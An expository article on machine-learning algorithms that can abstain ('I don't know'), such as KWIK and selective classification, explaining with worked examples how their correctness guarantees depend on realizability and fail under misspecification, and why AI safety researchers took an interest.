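# Realizability assumptions and the failure of abstention guarantees under misspecification

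## Learners that may answer "I don't know", and what their guarantees assume

Some machine-learning algorithms, called learners here, can respond to an input with either a label or the symbol ⊥, which means "I don't know". Outputting ⊥ is called abstention. For a number of these learners, theorists have proved that any label the learner outputs is correct, or correct to within a chosen tolerance. The proofs assume realizability, which means that the true rule connecting inputs to labels is one of the rules the learner considers. In practice, people can rarely verify this assumption and often have good reason to think it false. Researchers in learning theory and statistics study what happens to the guarantees when it is false. AI safety researchers study this too, because some of them hoped to build on such guarantees.

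Each input x, such as a photograph or a hospital record, has a correct label y, such as a diagnosis or a number. A true function h\* assigns each input its label. The learner is not given h\*. It has a hypothesis class H, a set of candidate functions from inputs to labels, and it uses the labels it has seen to narrow H down. H might contain four simple rules, or the functions defined by every possible setting of a neural network's weights.

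Abstaining makes sense where an error does much more harm than a delay. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, give the examples of credit-card fraud and medical diagnosis, where a human takes over the cases on which the learner abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace the idea to work by Chow in 1957. They also point out that a learner can trivially reach zero error by abstaining on everything. A useful guarantee must therefore also limit abstentions. Some theorists cap their number, and others set a minimum answer rate, which is the share of inputs on which the learner does not abstain.

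### The KWIK protocol

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, gave the strictest version of such a guarantee, usually called KWIK after the title. They were motivated by reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and its actions determine what data it sees next. In their example, an agent must find the lowest-cost of three routes through a small network. Each edge has a known vector of three numbers, and the cost of crossing it is the dot product of that vector with a hidden weight vector w = (1, 2, 0).

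The agent takes the middle route, which has the fewest edges, on its first trip. It crosses four edges marked (1, 1, 1), each costing 3, and one marked (1, 0, 0), costing 1, for a total of 13. An ordinary regression might fit the weights (1, 1, 1), which match every cost seen so far. With those weights, the predicted cost of each of the other two routes is 14, so the agent stays on the middle route forever and never discovers that the top route costs 12.

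A KWIK learner works out which edge costs follow from the data it has seen. The bottom route has an edge marked (0, 1, 1), which equals (1, 1, 1) − (1, 0, 0), so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2 whatever w is. The top route has edges marked (0, 0, 1), which is not a linear combination of the observed vectors. The learner therefore outputs ⊥, and the agent tries the top route and finds that it is the cheapest. With d numbers per edge, the agent makes at most d suboptimal trips this way.

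The general protocol runs as follows.

1. The learner and the environment both know H, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ.
2. The environment picks the true function h\* from H, and may pick the worst one for the learner.
3. At each step the environment picks an input x, again as unhelpfully as it likes.
4. The learner outputs a prediction ŷ or ⊥.
5. A prediction must satisfy |ŷ − y| ≤ ε, where y = h\*(x). One miss makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must not exceed δ.
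6. After ⊥, and only then, the learner observes the label, possibly with noise.
7. Over the whole run the number of abstentions must not exceed a bound B(ε, δ), ideally polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that define H.

Step 3 distinguishes KWIK from the more familiar PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, in which inputs come from a fixed distribution and the learner gets all its labels at the start. A KWIK guarantee assumes nothing about where inputs come from, so it still holds when the learner's behaviour affects which inputs come next.

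Step 6 matters because a learner that gives a confident wrong answer receives no label afterwards, and so has no sign that it was wrong. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, instead uses a variant in which the true label is revealed after every round.

The noise in step 6 can take two forms. Either the label has a random error that averages to zero, or y is itself a probability and the learner sees a 1 with probability y and a 0 otherwise. The simplest case of the second form is a biased coin. The learner abstains while it collects tosses, then averages them to estimate the bias. Li and colleagues show that (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) abstentions are enough to estimate the bias to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, 185 tosses are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence.

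Step 7 caps the number of abstentions. As *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) observes, KWIK treats abstention as a short-term measure, with the learner abstaining finitely many times and then answering everything. Li and colleagues add that the cap should hold even if h\* lies outside H, although the answers need not be accurate in that case. This requirement is awkward because the learner must stop abstaining even when it has no guarantee of being right. The last open problem in their paper is how to adapt KWIK to a target from outside the class.

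A KWIK learner can need many abstentions even when all its assumptions hold. Sayedi and colleagues describe a class in which each function labels exactly one string of n bits positive and all others negative. A learner that is allowed one mistake can predict "negative" until it errs, and the error identifies the function. A KWIK learner is not allowed that mistake, so it has to abstain on every new string until the positive one appears, which can take 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions, or more than a million for 20-bit strings.

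### Version spaces, posteriors and the rule of agreement

A learner needs a record of which hypotheses it has not ruled out. The simplest is the version space, the set of hypotheses in H that agree with every label seen so far. The term comes from *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977), which used the idea in a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy. For example, H might contain four threshold rules for whole numbers, where rule i labels x positive if x ≤ i and negative otherwise, for i from 1 to 4. If the learner sees that 2 is positive, rule 1 is ruled out, and rules 2, 3 and 4 form the version space. All three label 1 positive and 5 negative, but they disagree on both 3 and 4.

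A Bayesian learner keeps a graded record. It starts with a prior, a probability P(h) for each hypothesis, and after seeing evidence e it moves to the posterior given by Bayes' law,

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}.$$

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, suggests thinking of the hypotheses as experts and the posterior as the learner's trust in each one. In the threshold example, suppose the four rules have equal priors. If labels are never wrong, the posterior puts one third on each surviving rule and nothing on rule 1, so it carries the same information as the version space. If each label has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, rule 1 keeps about 3.6 percent despite being contradicted, and the others get about 32 percent each.

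With either kind of record, the learner answers when the surviving hypotheses agree and abstains when they don't. Hypotheses in a version space agree when they all give the same label or, for numeric labels, when their predictions are close enough together. A Bayesian learner can require agreement among the hypotheses that hold nearly all of the posterior probability. The enumeration algorithm of Li and colleagues applies this rule to inputs that arrive one by one, while El-Yaniv and Wiener apply it after a batch of random training examples.

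The rule is still in use. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) applies it to pools of test images. The method obtains labels for a few images, then labels another only when every classifier that fits those labels, and whose output changes no faster than a set rate, gives it the same label. Khosravani notes that the guarantees certify only agreement within this class of classifiers, and that further conditions are needed for agreement to imply correctness.

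### Realizability and four ways it can fail

Most of this literature also assumes realizability, h\* ∈ H. As El-Yaniv and Wiener explain, if the true function is in H and the labels are clean, no label can eliminate it, so it stays in the version space, and when all the functions there agree on a label, that label is correct. In the Bayesian counterpart, as *Embedded Agency* states it, the prior gives at least some probability to the process generating the observations.

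Misspecification is the failure of realizability, and an agnostic guarantee is one that does not assume realizability. If the edge marked (0, 1, 1) in the route-finding example carries a toll of 5, its cost rises from 2 to 7. The learner still predicts 3 − 1 = 2 instead of abstaining, because every w that fits its data gives that answer, and it considers only linear costs. Its data contain no sign of the toll, and it will not discover the error unless it crosses that edge.

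A toll on one edge is a mild and fairly specific kind of misspecification. Other kinds cause different problems, and theorists have addressed them with different substitute assumptions.

| How realizability fails | What may still hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere | Some hypothesis stays within D of the true function on every input | Costs that bend a little away from linear |
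| One hypothesis is right except on a few inputs | Some hypothesis is right on all but at most l inputs | Linear costs, plus a toll on one edge |
| Chance flips some of the labels | The true function may be in H, but each observed label is wrong with probability ν | An annotator who mislabels one image in twenty |
| The probability model has the wrong form | Some distribution in the model comes closest to the true one | A model with equal noise everywhere, when the data are noisier in some regions |

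In the first row, D is the approximation error. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) based a version of KWIK on it in *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. The second row is the l-bias assumption of Zhang and Chaudhuri, who study learners allowed a fixed number of mistakes and recover KWIK by setting that number to zero.

The third row needs a caveat, since the true function h\* may well be in H even though some recorded labels disagree with it. One flipped label contradicts h\*, so a learner that discards every contradicted hypothesis discards the right one. Noise causes this failure only when the learner's method doesn't account for it. The coin learner tolerates a lot of noise because its hypotheses are probabilities and its method allows for variation between tosses.

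In the fourth row the hypotheses are whole probability distributions, and a learner can have the average right but the spread wrong. Bayesian learning still has one guarantee that doesn't require realizability, which *Embedded Agency* describes as a relative bounded loss. If the score is the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to what actually happened, its total score falls short of any hypothesis h's by at most log(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the prior. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, the shortfall is at most 10 bits. But the hypotheses may all be poor, and the bound applies only to the running total, whereas an abstaining learner is supposed to provide assurance about each answer it gives.

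### Why AI safety researchers took an interest

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) is an agenda of eight research problems by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The first problem, "inductive ambiguity identification", is to get a system to detect cases that its training data leave undecided, and to ask a human about those cases and as few others as possible.

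Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so it had learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that would detect that it had seen no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and request clarification from the user. A learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would do so. The two hypotheses disagree about an American tank in sunshine, so the learner outputs ⊥.

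They want a guarantee that after a certain period the system "makes zero significant mistakes", because, they argue, one small error in a safety-critical system can be catastrophic. Of the alternatives they consider, conformal prediction, which outputs sets of labels containing the true one at a chosen rate such as 95 percent, still permits such an error. Most active learning, in which the learner chooses what to have labelled, assumes either a very simple hypothesis class or test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. The second assumption fails once the Soviets hear about the classifier and start disguising their tanks. They cite KWIK as a precedent because it allows arbitrary inputs and, under its conditions, makes no errors.

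*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) is motivated by errors that no later good behaviour can repair, such as a self-driving car's fatal crash. One remedy is to let the system ask a mentor when a situation looks unfamiliar. Capable mentors are expensive, so Plaut also studies a learner that has no mentor and whose only precaution is to abstain from acting.

Taylor and colleagues wrote that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few variables, and that the framework makes a "strong realizability assumption". If that assumption fails, the right hypothesis may never have been among the plausible ones. In a talk the same year, which MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor said that the actual universe won't be in the class because "your hypotheses need to fit in your head".

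*Embedded Agency* turns that remark into an argument. An agent that is part of its environment can't model the environment exactly without also modelling itself exactly, which would take a self-model as big as the whole agent. Misspecification is therefore normal for a system that acts in the real world, and more computing power does not remove it, because the extra hardware must be modelled too. A narrow task such as classifying tanks doesn't require an exact model of the universe, and some hypothesis may be right on every input that comes up. That becomes less likely as the task widens, and Taylor and colleagues were concerned with highly capable systems acting in the world at large. For those systems, they wanted a learner that detects when the world contains patterns none of its hypotheses can capture, and abstains for that reason. Under the rule of agreement, a learner does not abstain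 when its hypotheses all miss the same pattern, because they then agree.

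## Where the proofs need the true function to be in the class

An abstention guarantee has two parts, accurate answers and a limit on abstentions, and theorists prove them separately. In the algorithms below, only the proof of accuracy assumes realizability, and it uses the assumption in a single line. The limit on abstentions holds whatever the true function is.

### Enumerating a finite class

The enumeration algorithm of Li and colleagues applies the rule of agreement to any finite class H with noise-free labels. It starts with all of H as its version space. After each abstention, it observes the label and deletes every hypothesis that predicted a different one.

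The learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. It abstains only when two remaining hypotheses disagree, and they can't both match the label it then observes, so each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis. After |H| − 1 abstentions, at most one hypothesis is left, so there can be no further disagreement. This argument doesn't depend on where the labels come from.

The argument for accuracy depends on realizability, the assumption that h\* starts in the version space. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) restates the argument that the learner never deletes h\*, so a unanimous label is correct. Without realizability, the remaining hypotheses could all agree on a wrong label.

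Suppose the inputs are ten doses of a drug, numbered 1 to 10, and a positive label means that the dose helps. H contains 11 threshold rules, one for each t from 1 to 11. Each rule labels doses positive from t upward, so t = 11 labels every dose negative. The drug helps only at doses 4 to 7 and is toxic above that. No rule in H labels every dose correctly, and the best one, t = 4, is wrong on doses 8, 9 and 10.

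| Dose | True label | Learner's output | Thresholds left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | + | ⊥ | 1 to 5 |
| 2 | − | ⊥ | 3, 4, 5 |
| 9 | − | + | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | − | ⊥ | 4, 5 |
| 4 | + | ⊥ | 4 |
| 8 | − | + | 4 |

All three remaining thresholds label dose 9 positive, so the learner recommends a toxic dose. Under KWIK the learner sees no label when it answers, so it will recommend dose 9 again the next time. By the end of the run it has abstained four times, within its limit of ten, and the four labels it has seen all fit t = 4.

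The order of the inputs determines which mistakes the learner makes. If dose 9 comes first, the 11 thresholds disagree and the learner abstains. The negative label then leaves only t = 10 and t = 11, which both label dose 5 negative, so the learner now rejects a dose that helps. If dose 10 comes next, only t = 11 remains, and the learner rejects all four helpful doses from then on. That is one more mistake than t = 4 would make, so the last remaining hypothesis need not be the best in the class.

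Li and colleagues built in a check for misspecification. If the version space is ever empty, h\* is not in H. But with only two possible labels, a KWIK learner's version space can never become empty. The learner observes a label only after the remaining hypotheses have disagreed, so each label is predicted by at least one of them, and that hypothesis remains if the label arrives.

The check can work if the learner receives more labels. In the variant that Sayedi and colleagues study, the learner receives the true label after every round, and the negative label on dose 9 eliminates t = 3, 4 and 5 together. This shows that something is wrong, but the learner has already given one wrong answer and has no hypothesis left for the next dose. It also can't distinguish a wrong class from an incorrectly recorded label.

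Labels with more possible values also help. Li and colleagues describe a learner that predicts the distance from any point on a plane to a hidden location. Each label places the location on a circle around the input, and three circles whose centres are not in line share at most one point, so three abstentions are enough. If the labels are driving distances instead, the three circles will usually share no point, and the learner will find that no hypothesis fits.

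### The linear-span algorithm

The route-finding learner described earlier is a special case of an algorithm that Balsubramani describes for noise-free linear functions. Each input x is a list of n numbers, and H contains every function of the form w · x. The learner stores each input on which it abstains, along with its label. When a new input x arrives, the learner solves a system of linear equations to check whether x is a linear combination of the stored inputs. If x = Σ aᵢxᵢ, it outputs the same combination of the stored labels, Σ aᵢyᵢ. Otherwise it abstains.

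The proof that its answers are correct is one line long:

$$h^*(x) = h^*\Big(\sum_i a_i x_i\Big) = \sum_i a_i\, h^*(x_i) = \sum_i a_i\, y_i$$

The first equality rewrites x, and the last substitutes the stored labels. The middle equality holds because h\* is linear, which is the realizability assumption for this class.

The limit on abstentions also doesn't require the true function to be in the class. Each input the learner stores is linearly independent of those already stored, and an n-dimensional space contains at most n linearly independent vectors. The learner therefore abstains at most n times, whatever the labels are.

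Suppose the inputs are the two sides of a rectangle and the label is its area, which is not a linear function of the sides. The learner abstains on (1, 1) and (1, 2) and observes areas of 1 and 2. Every other pair of sides is a linear combination of these two. For example, (3, 4) is 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, 2), so the learner outputs 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, but the true area is 12. The learner has used both its abstentions, so it will answer every later input in the same way without abstaining.

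The learner can't detect the problem from its stored labels either, because for any n independent inputs and any labels, some w fits them exactly. Like the enumeration learner with two labels, it collects only data that some function in its class fits. An only slightly curved function would usually cause smaller errors, although large coefficients aᵢ can multiply them.

### The consistent selective strategy

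El-Yaniv and Wiener call their batch version of the rule of agreement a "consistent selective strategy". It forms the version space from m randomly drawn examples. The proof of accuracy is the same as for enumeration, and the error is zero with certainty rather than just with high probability. In *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (2015), Wiener and El-Yaniv describe the result as a "perfect classifier" in the noise-free realizable setting.

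No strategy that is certain to make no errors can answer more inputs than one that answers whenever all the survivors (the functions in H that fit the training data) agree. Suppose a rival answers an input on which two survivors, h₁ and h₂, disagree, and gives h₁'s label. If h₂ had been the true function, the training data would have been the same and the rival would have been wrong. This argument assumes that any function in H could be the true one. A learner that must also guard against functions outside H that fit the data therefore has to abstain wherever they disagree with the current survivors.

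For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener guarantee an answer rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, of at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\left((\ln 2)\,\min\{|H|, |X|\} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. With 11 thresholds, ten doses and 100 random labels, the learner answers at least 90 percent of cases, with 95 percent confidence. The proof considers sets of hypotheses that often disagree, and bounds the chance that all the members of such a set survive. A training input on which they disagree eliminates at least one of them, whatever its label is. So this part of the guarantee, too, goes through when the class is wrong: with high probability, either the version space is empty or the learner answers most inputs.

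A batch learner is more likely to end up with an empty version space, because it sees every training label. In the drug example, one positive label and one label from dose 8, 9 or 10 are enough to empty it. But if those three doses make up only 2 percent of cases, there is a 36 percent chance that 50 random examples will include none of them. The learner then has no sign that the true function is outside its class, and once it has seen a positive label, it recommends all three doses. These errors stay rare as long as future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, but they may become more common if people respond to the learner's recommendations by trying higher doses.

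The version space of linear classifiers is infinite, so El-Yaniv and Wiener test for agreement indirectly. They add the new input to the training set with a positive label, then with a negative one, and check each time whether some linear classifier fits the whole set. The learner abstains if both checks succeed. Taken literally, this rule never abstains when the version space is empty, because both checks then fail. Implementations have to handle that case separately.

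### Unanimous prediction on real questions

In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) tried the rule of agreement on semantic parsing, the task of translating an English question into a formal query that a computer can run. The class was known not to contain the true function for this task. Their model treats a question as a collection of words and a query as a collection of symbols called predicates. It assumes that each word always contributes the same predicates, and that the query is the sum of the words' contributions.

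Such a model is linear, so the linear-span proof applies to it. If the training data contain "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa", the learner can work out "area of Ohio" by taking the first, subtracting the second and adding the third. Khani and colleagues also found a test that takes little computation to check whether all the mappings consistent with the training data agree on a question. They pick two of these mappings suitably at random, and if the two agree, then with probability 1 they all do.

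On artificial data that satisfied the assumptions, the method never gave a wrong answer, even when an adversary chose which examples it received. A least-squares model that abstained when its outputs were too far from whole numbers made errors. On GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography with 600 for training and 280 for testing, the method's precision, the share of its answers that were correct, was 100 percent at every training size. Its recall, the share of the test set that it recovered, reached 70 percent for predicates and 59 percent for complete queries. The best earlier system cited in the paper had 91.1 percent precision and recall, with no guarantee.

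Khani and colleagues state that their modelling assumptions are incorrect for this data. For instance, "largest" translates to one predicate in "largest river" and another in "largest city". A learner that translates word by word and has seen "largest river", "river" and "city" would work out "largest" by subtracting "river" from "largest river", then confidently use the river predicate to translate "largest city".

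They avoided this error by using pairs of adjacent words instead of single words. They also merged two predicates and removed, as noise, every training example that their fitted linear model could not reproduce exactly. Such an example may well be noise, but it may also be evidence that the class is wrong, and this procedure discards it either way. So they got the perfect score with a class they had repaired by hand and data they had filtered to fit it.

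The test set is also small. A recall of 59 percent means about 165 complete queries, and a method with a 1.8 percent error rate would still have a 5 percent chance of getting all 165 right. The result is good evidence that unanimity can work well when a class is nearly right and the test questions resemble the training ones, but it can't replace the missing line of the proof, which was supposed to cover any question.

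### What it costs to enlarge the class

An obvious way to ensure that H contains the true function is to add more functions to H. This is easy in the drug example, because there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label ten doses and H can include all of them.

After the learner sees the labels for doses 5 and 2, 256 of the 1,024 hypotheses in H still fit the data. On dose 9, 128 of these give a positive label and 128 a negative one, so the learner abstains. The same happens on every unseen dose, because flipping a remaining hypothesis's label on that dose gives another hypothesis in H that also fits the data. The learner never makes a mistake, but it answers only on doses whose labels it has already observed. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, concludes more generally that a learner with no restriction on its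 hypotheses, and no preference among them, cannot generalize.

Li and colleagues call this kind of learner the memorization algorithm. It abstains at most once per possible input, which is tolerable for ten doses but useless for photographs, where the same input rarely appears twice. In their example, a bar has one patron who starts fights and another who always stops them. With ten patrons there are 90 ways to choose the pair, so enumeration abstains fewer than 90 times, while memorization may need to see all 1,024 possible groups of patrons. Enumeration has this advantage only if the bar has exactly one patron of each kind.

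Using thresholds doesn't always reduce the number of abstentions, since Sayedi and colleagues show that the limit of |H| − 1 is tight for a class of this kind. If the environment presents doses 1 to 10 in order and every label is negative, each label removes only one threshold, and the learner abstains on all ten. A small class helps when the inputs come in a better order, as in the run above, where two labels were enough for the learner to answer eight of the ten doses.

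A moderate enlargement of H is often a better compromise. Suppose H contains every interval of doses, so that the drug may stop helping at some point. There are 56 such rules, counting the one that labels every dose negative, and they include all the thresholds and the true function. After seeing the labels for 5 and 2, the learner answers only doses 1, 2 and 5, and correctly abstains on dose 9. It gives up five of the eight answers that the threshold learner would have given, but three of those five were wrong. This repair works only because someone guessed how the thresholds might fail. Once the learner has seen the negative label on 9, every interval consistent with the labels makes 10 negative, so the learner would be wrong if dose 10 helped.

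Li and colleagues' union algorithm makes this kind of enlargement systematic. It runs a separate KWIK learner for each of several classes, and abstains if any learner abstains or if two of them give different answers. In their example, one class contains straight lines and the other contains distances from an unknown point on a line. After the labels 2 for input 2 and 4 for input 8, the straight-line learner predicts 5/3 for input 1 and the distance learner predicts 3. The union algorithm abstains, observes the label 3 and drops the straight-line class, whereas the straight-line learner alone would have answered 5/3. The number of abstentions is at most the sum of the learners' separate limits, plus one for each class the algorithm drops, so adding a few classes raises the limit only a little. If none of the classes contains the true function, the learners can still agree on a wrong answer.

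Khani and colleagues enlarged their class to speed up computation. They first allowed a word to contribute a fractional number of predicates, and then a negative number. Each step added consistent mappings, so the mappings all agreed on fewer questions. On GeoQuery, however, the class with negative contributions fitted the data better, because one predicate appears in every query unless the question contains a proper noun. A model can express that only if a proper noun can subtract a predicate.

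With an infinite class, the answer rate can be zero even when the class is far from containing every labeling. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this with straight lines in a plane. The inputs lie on two circular arcs that curve toward each other, and the true line passes between them. The region that every line consistent with the training labels marks as positive is a polygon whose corners are the training points on one arc. The polygon touches the arc only at those corners, so a new point on the arc almost surely falls outside it. The same holds for the negative region and the other arc. The answer rate is therefore zero however many labels the learner has, even though the true line is in the class. But when the inputs are drawn from a finite mixture of Gaussians, they prove that the answer rate for the same linear classifiers approaches 100 percent as the training set grows.

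Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, proposed starting with a small class and extending it only when no hypothesis fits the labels. Their program had to learn when a particular method solves an integral. Its training examples included the fifth and seventh powers of cosine as positive cases and another power as a negative one, but its hypothesis language had no expression that covered both positive cases and excluded the negative one. One could derive the missing concept, "odd integer", by analysing why the method had worked on the seventh power, and then add it to the language.

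This keeps the class small for as long as the data allow, but it requires a trainer who labels every example correctly. A KWIK learner with two possible labels has no such trainer because it sees labels only where its hypotheses disagree. It therefore never encounters the contradiction that should prompt it to extend the class.

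## When every hypothesis is slightly wrong: agnostic KWIK learning

A KWIK learner must answer to within ε of the true label, however small an ε the user picks. Balsubramani notes that this requirement makes no sense when the true function is outside the class, and that a definition for that case has to relax it. Szita and Szepesvári do so by tying the permitted error to the approximation error D, which is the largest gap between the true function h\* and the hypothesis closest to it:

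$$D = \min_{h \in H}\, \max_{x}\, |h(x) - h^*(x)|$$

In the agnostic KWIK model, every answer must be within rD + ε of the true label. The factor r sets how many times worse the learner may do than the closest hypothesis. The other KWIK rules stay the same, and the two models are the same when D is zero.

Szita and Szepesvári prove that an efficient learner of this kind still gives an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm, but find that learning can be much slower than in the standard model, even on simple problems. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, assumes even less and studies agents that compete with the best policy in a class that may not contain an optimal one.

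Because the worst input determines D, the model suits numeric labels and errors that are small everywhere. With yes-or-no labels coded as 1 and 0, a hypothesis that is wrong on a single input is off by 1 there. If every hypothesis is wrong somewhere, D is 1, so a guarantee of 2D permits any answer.

### A finite class

For a finite class and noise-free labels, enumeration needs only two changes. After abstaining, the learner deletes a hypothesis only if its prediction missed the label by more than D. When a new input arrives, the learner compares the lowest and highest predictions of the surviving hypotheses. It answers with their midpoint if they differ by at most 2(D + ε), and abstains otherwise.

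The closest hypothesis, g, never misses a label by more than D, so the learner never deletes it. The midpoint is within D + ε of every surviving prediction, including g(x), and g(x) is within D of the true label. The error is therefore at most 2D + ε.

The learner still abstains at most |H| − 1 times. It abstains only when two surviving hypotheses make predictions more than 2D apart. No label can be within D of both predictions, so the learner deletes at least one of the two. As with ordinary enumeration, only the proof of accuracy needs an assumption, which is now that some hypothesis stays within D of the truth.

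Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by a roughly fixed amount per milligram. H contains five rules, which predict a drop of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 points per milligram. The true drop stays within 2 points of the third rule's prediction at every dose, so D = 2, and the user sets ε = 0.5. The learner then answers whenever the surviving rules' predictions differ by at most 5 points.

| Dose (mg) | Surviving predictions | Learner's output | True effect | Rules left afterwards |
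|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 10 | ⊥ | 8 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 9 to 15 | ⊥ | 11 | 3, 4 |
| 5 | 15 and 20 | 17.5 | 13 | 3, 4 |
| 10 | 30 and 40 | ⊥ | 29 | 3 |

The answer at 5 mg is wrong by 4.5 points, the most the guarantee allows. Ordinary enumeration does worse. After the first label, it keeps only rule 4, the one rule that predicts exactly 8, and never abstains again. At 10 mg it answers 40, which is wrong by 11 points.

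### Why the error can reach 2D

The closest hypothesis is never off by more than D, but no learner can guarantee that its own errors stay near D, even when H contains just two constant functions, −D and +D.

Suppose the environment never repeats an input and shows the label 0 each time the learner abstains. These labels are exactly D away from both hypotheses, so no number of them can rule out either one. If the learner ever answers, the environment makes the true label at that input either −2D or +2D, whichever is farther from the answer, so the error is at least 2D.

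This choice of labels is allowed. If the true label is +2D at that input and 0 everywhere else, the constant +D is off by exactly D on every input. The environment can also choose the true function before the run starts, because it can compute when a deterministic learner will first answer and what the answer will be.

A learner that guarantees errors below 2D must abstain forever. The midpoint rule achieves r = 2 for every finite class, and no smaller r is possible in general when ε is small compared with D.

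### Small deviations and large extrapolations

Linear classes are harder. The linear-span algorithm answers whenever a new input is a combination Σ aᵢxᵢ of inputs whose labels it has stored. If h\* is only nearly linear, each stored label differs from the closest linear function by up to D, and the algorithm multiplies that deviation by aᵢ. The true label at the new input has a deviation of its own. Adding these up gives

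$$\Big|\sum_i a_i y_i - h^*(x)\Big| \;\le\; D\,\Big(1 + \sum_i |a_i|\Big)$$

In the route-finding example, the learner predicted the cost of one edge by subtracting the cost of a second from that of a third, and was off by 5 because it missed a toll. On those three edges alone, the closest linear function spreads this error evenly, with 5/3 on each edge, so D = 5/3. The coefficients are 1 and −1, so the formula allows an error of 3D = 5, which equals the learner's error.

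Larger coefficients do much more damage. Suppose the learner has to predict the temperature of a room over an hour, and H contains every straight line, so that the input at time t is (1, t). The learner stores readings at (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), which are 36 seconds apart. These two inputs span the plane, so the algorithm treats the temperature at the end of the hour, (1, 1), as known. It computes

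$$(1, 1) = -99\,(1, 0) + 100\,(1, 0.01)$$

and the error can reach (1 + 99 + 100)D = 200D. If the temperature stays within 0.1 degrees of a constant 20, the readings might be 19.9 and 20.1. The algorithm then extends a rise of 0.2 degrees in 36 seconds over the whole hour and predicts 39.9 degrees. The true temperature at that moment may be 19.9.

The midpoint rule prevents this. The surviving hypotheses are all the lines that pass within D of both readings, and at the end of the hour they spread over 398D, or almost 40 degrees, so the learner abstains. The proof of accuracy carries over unchanged from the finite case. The limit on abstentions doesn't, because H is infinite, and deleting some lines after each label can leave infinitely many others.

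### How many labels a linear class needs

Taylor and colleagues say the agnostic KWIK framework has "severe limitations", because even for a linear class the user may have to supply a number of labels exponential in the number of dimensions. That would defeat their aim of seldom asking a human.

A construction in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) explains where the exponential comes from. The paper adapts it from work by Du and colleagues on reinforcement learning. In d dimensions, at most d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. With 4,000 dimensions, there are about 485 million vectors of length 1 such that the dot product of any two is between −0.2 and 0.2.

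Suppose these vectors are the inputs, and the true function is 0 everywhere except possibly at one vector a, where it may be 1 or −1. In each case some linear function is within 0.2 of the true function at every input, so D is at most 0.2. For example, if the value at a is 1, the weight vector w = a gives exactly 1 at a and between −0.2 and 0.2 at every other input.

The environment presents the vectors one at a time and labels each one 0. However many zeros the learner has seen, the next vector may still be the exceptional one, with a label of 1 or −1. Any answer would be wrong by at least 1 for one of those two labels, so a learner that guarantees errors below 1 (5 × 0.2) must abstain on all 485 million vectors. If the true function were exactly linear, the linear-span algorithm would abstain at most 4,000 times.

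For a general r, the construction forces about exp(d/8r²) abstentions. This is exponential in d when r is fixed, but it stops being large once r is about √d. A learner that accepts errors of that size can need only a few labels. It fits a linear function to its stored labels by least squares, shrinking the weights slightly toward zero, and abstains only when the new input points mainly in a direction that the stored inputs barely cover. If the inputs and weights have bounded length, a standard volume argument shows that it abstains roughly d times, up to a logarithmic factor. When it answers, the deviations in n stored labels can move the answer by at most √n × D. Since n is close to d, the error is around √d × D.

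### The √d barrier

Lattimore and colleagues found the same trade-off for a learner that can choose its own inputs. The learner tries to find the best of many actions. It knows d features of each action, and the rewards are within D of some linear function of those features. It queries some actions, sees their exact rewards, and then names one action as its answer.

For some sets of features, finding an action whose reward is within rD of the best takes at least ½ exp((d − 1)/8r²) queries. With d = 1,000 features and r = 2, that is about 18 trillion. A learner that accepts a larger error needs far fewer queries. By querying at most 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen actions, it can estimate every reward to within D(1 + √(2d)) and find an action whose reward is within 2D(1 + √(2d)) of the best. With 1,000 features, this takes fewer than 8,000 queries and guarantees a reward within about 91D of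 the best.

The improvement comes from the choice of queries. Each estimate is a weighted sum of the observed rewards, as in the linear-span algorithm, and its error is at most D × (1 + the sum of the absolute weights). Lattimore and colleagues use Kiefer and Wolfowitz's 1960 theorem on experimental design to choose actions for which this sum never exceeds √(2d). In the temperature example, the learner would take its readings at the beginning and end of the hour instead of 36 seconds apart. Every moment in between is then a weighted average of the two inputs, so the absolute weights sum to 1 and the error bound falls from 200D to 2D.

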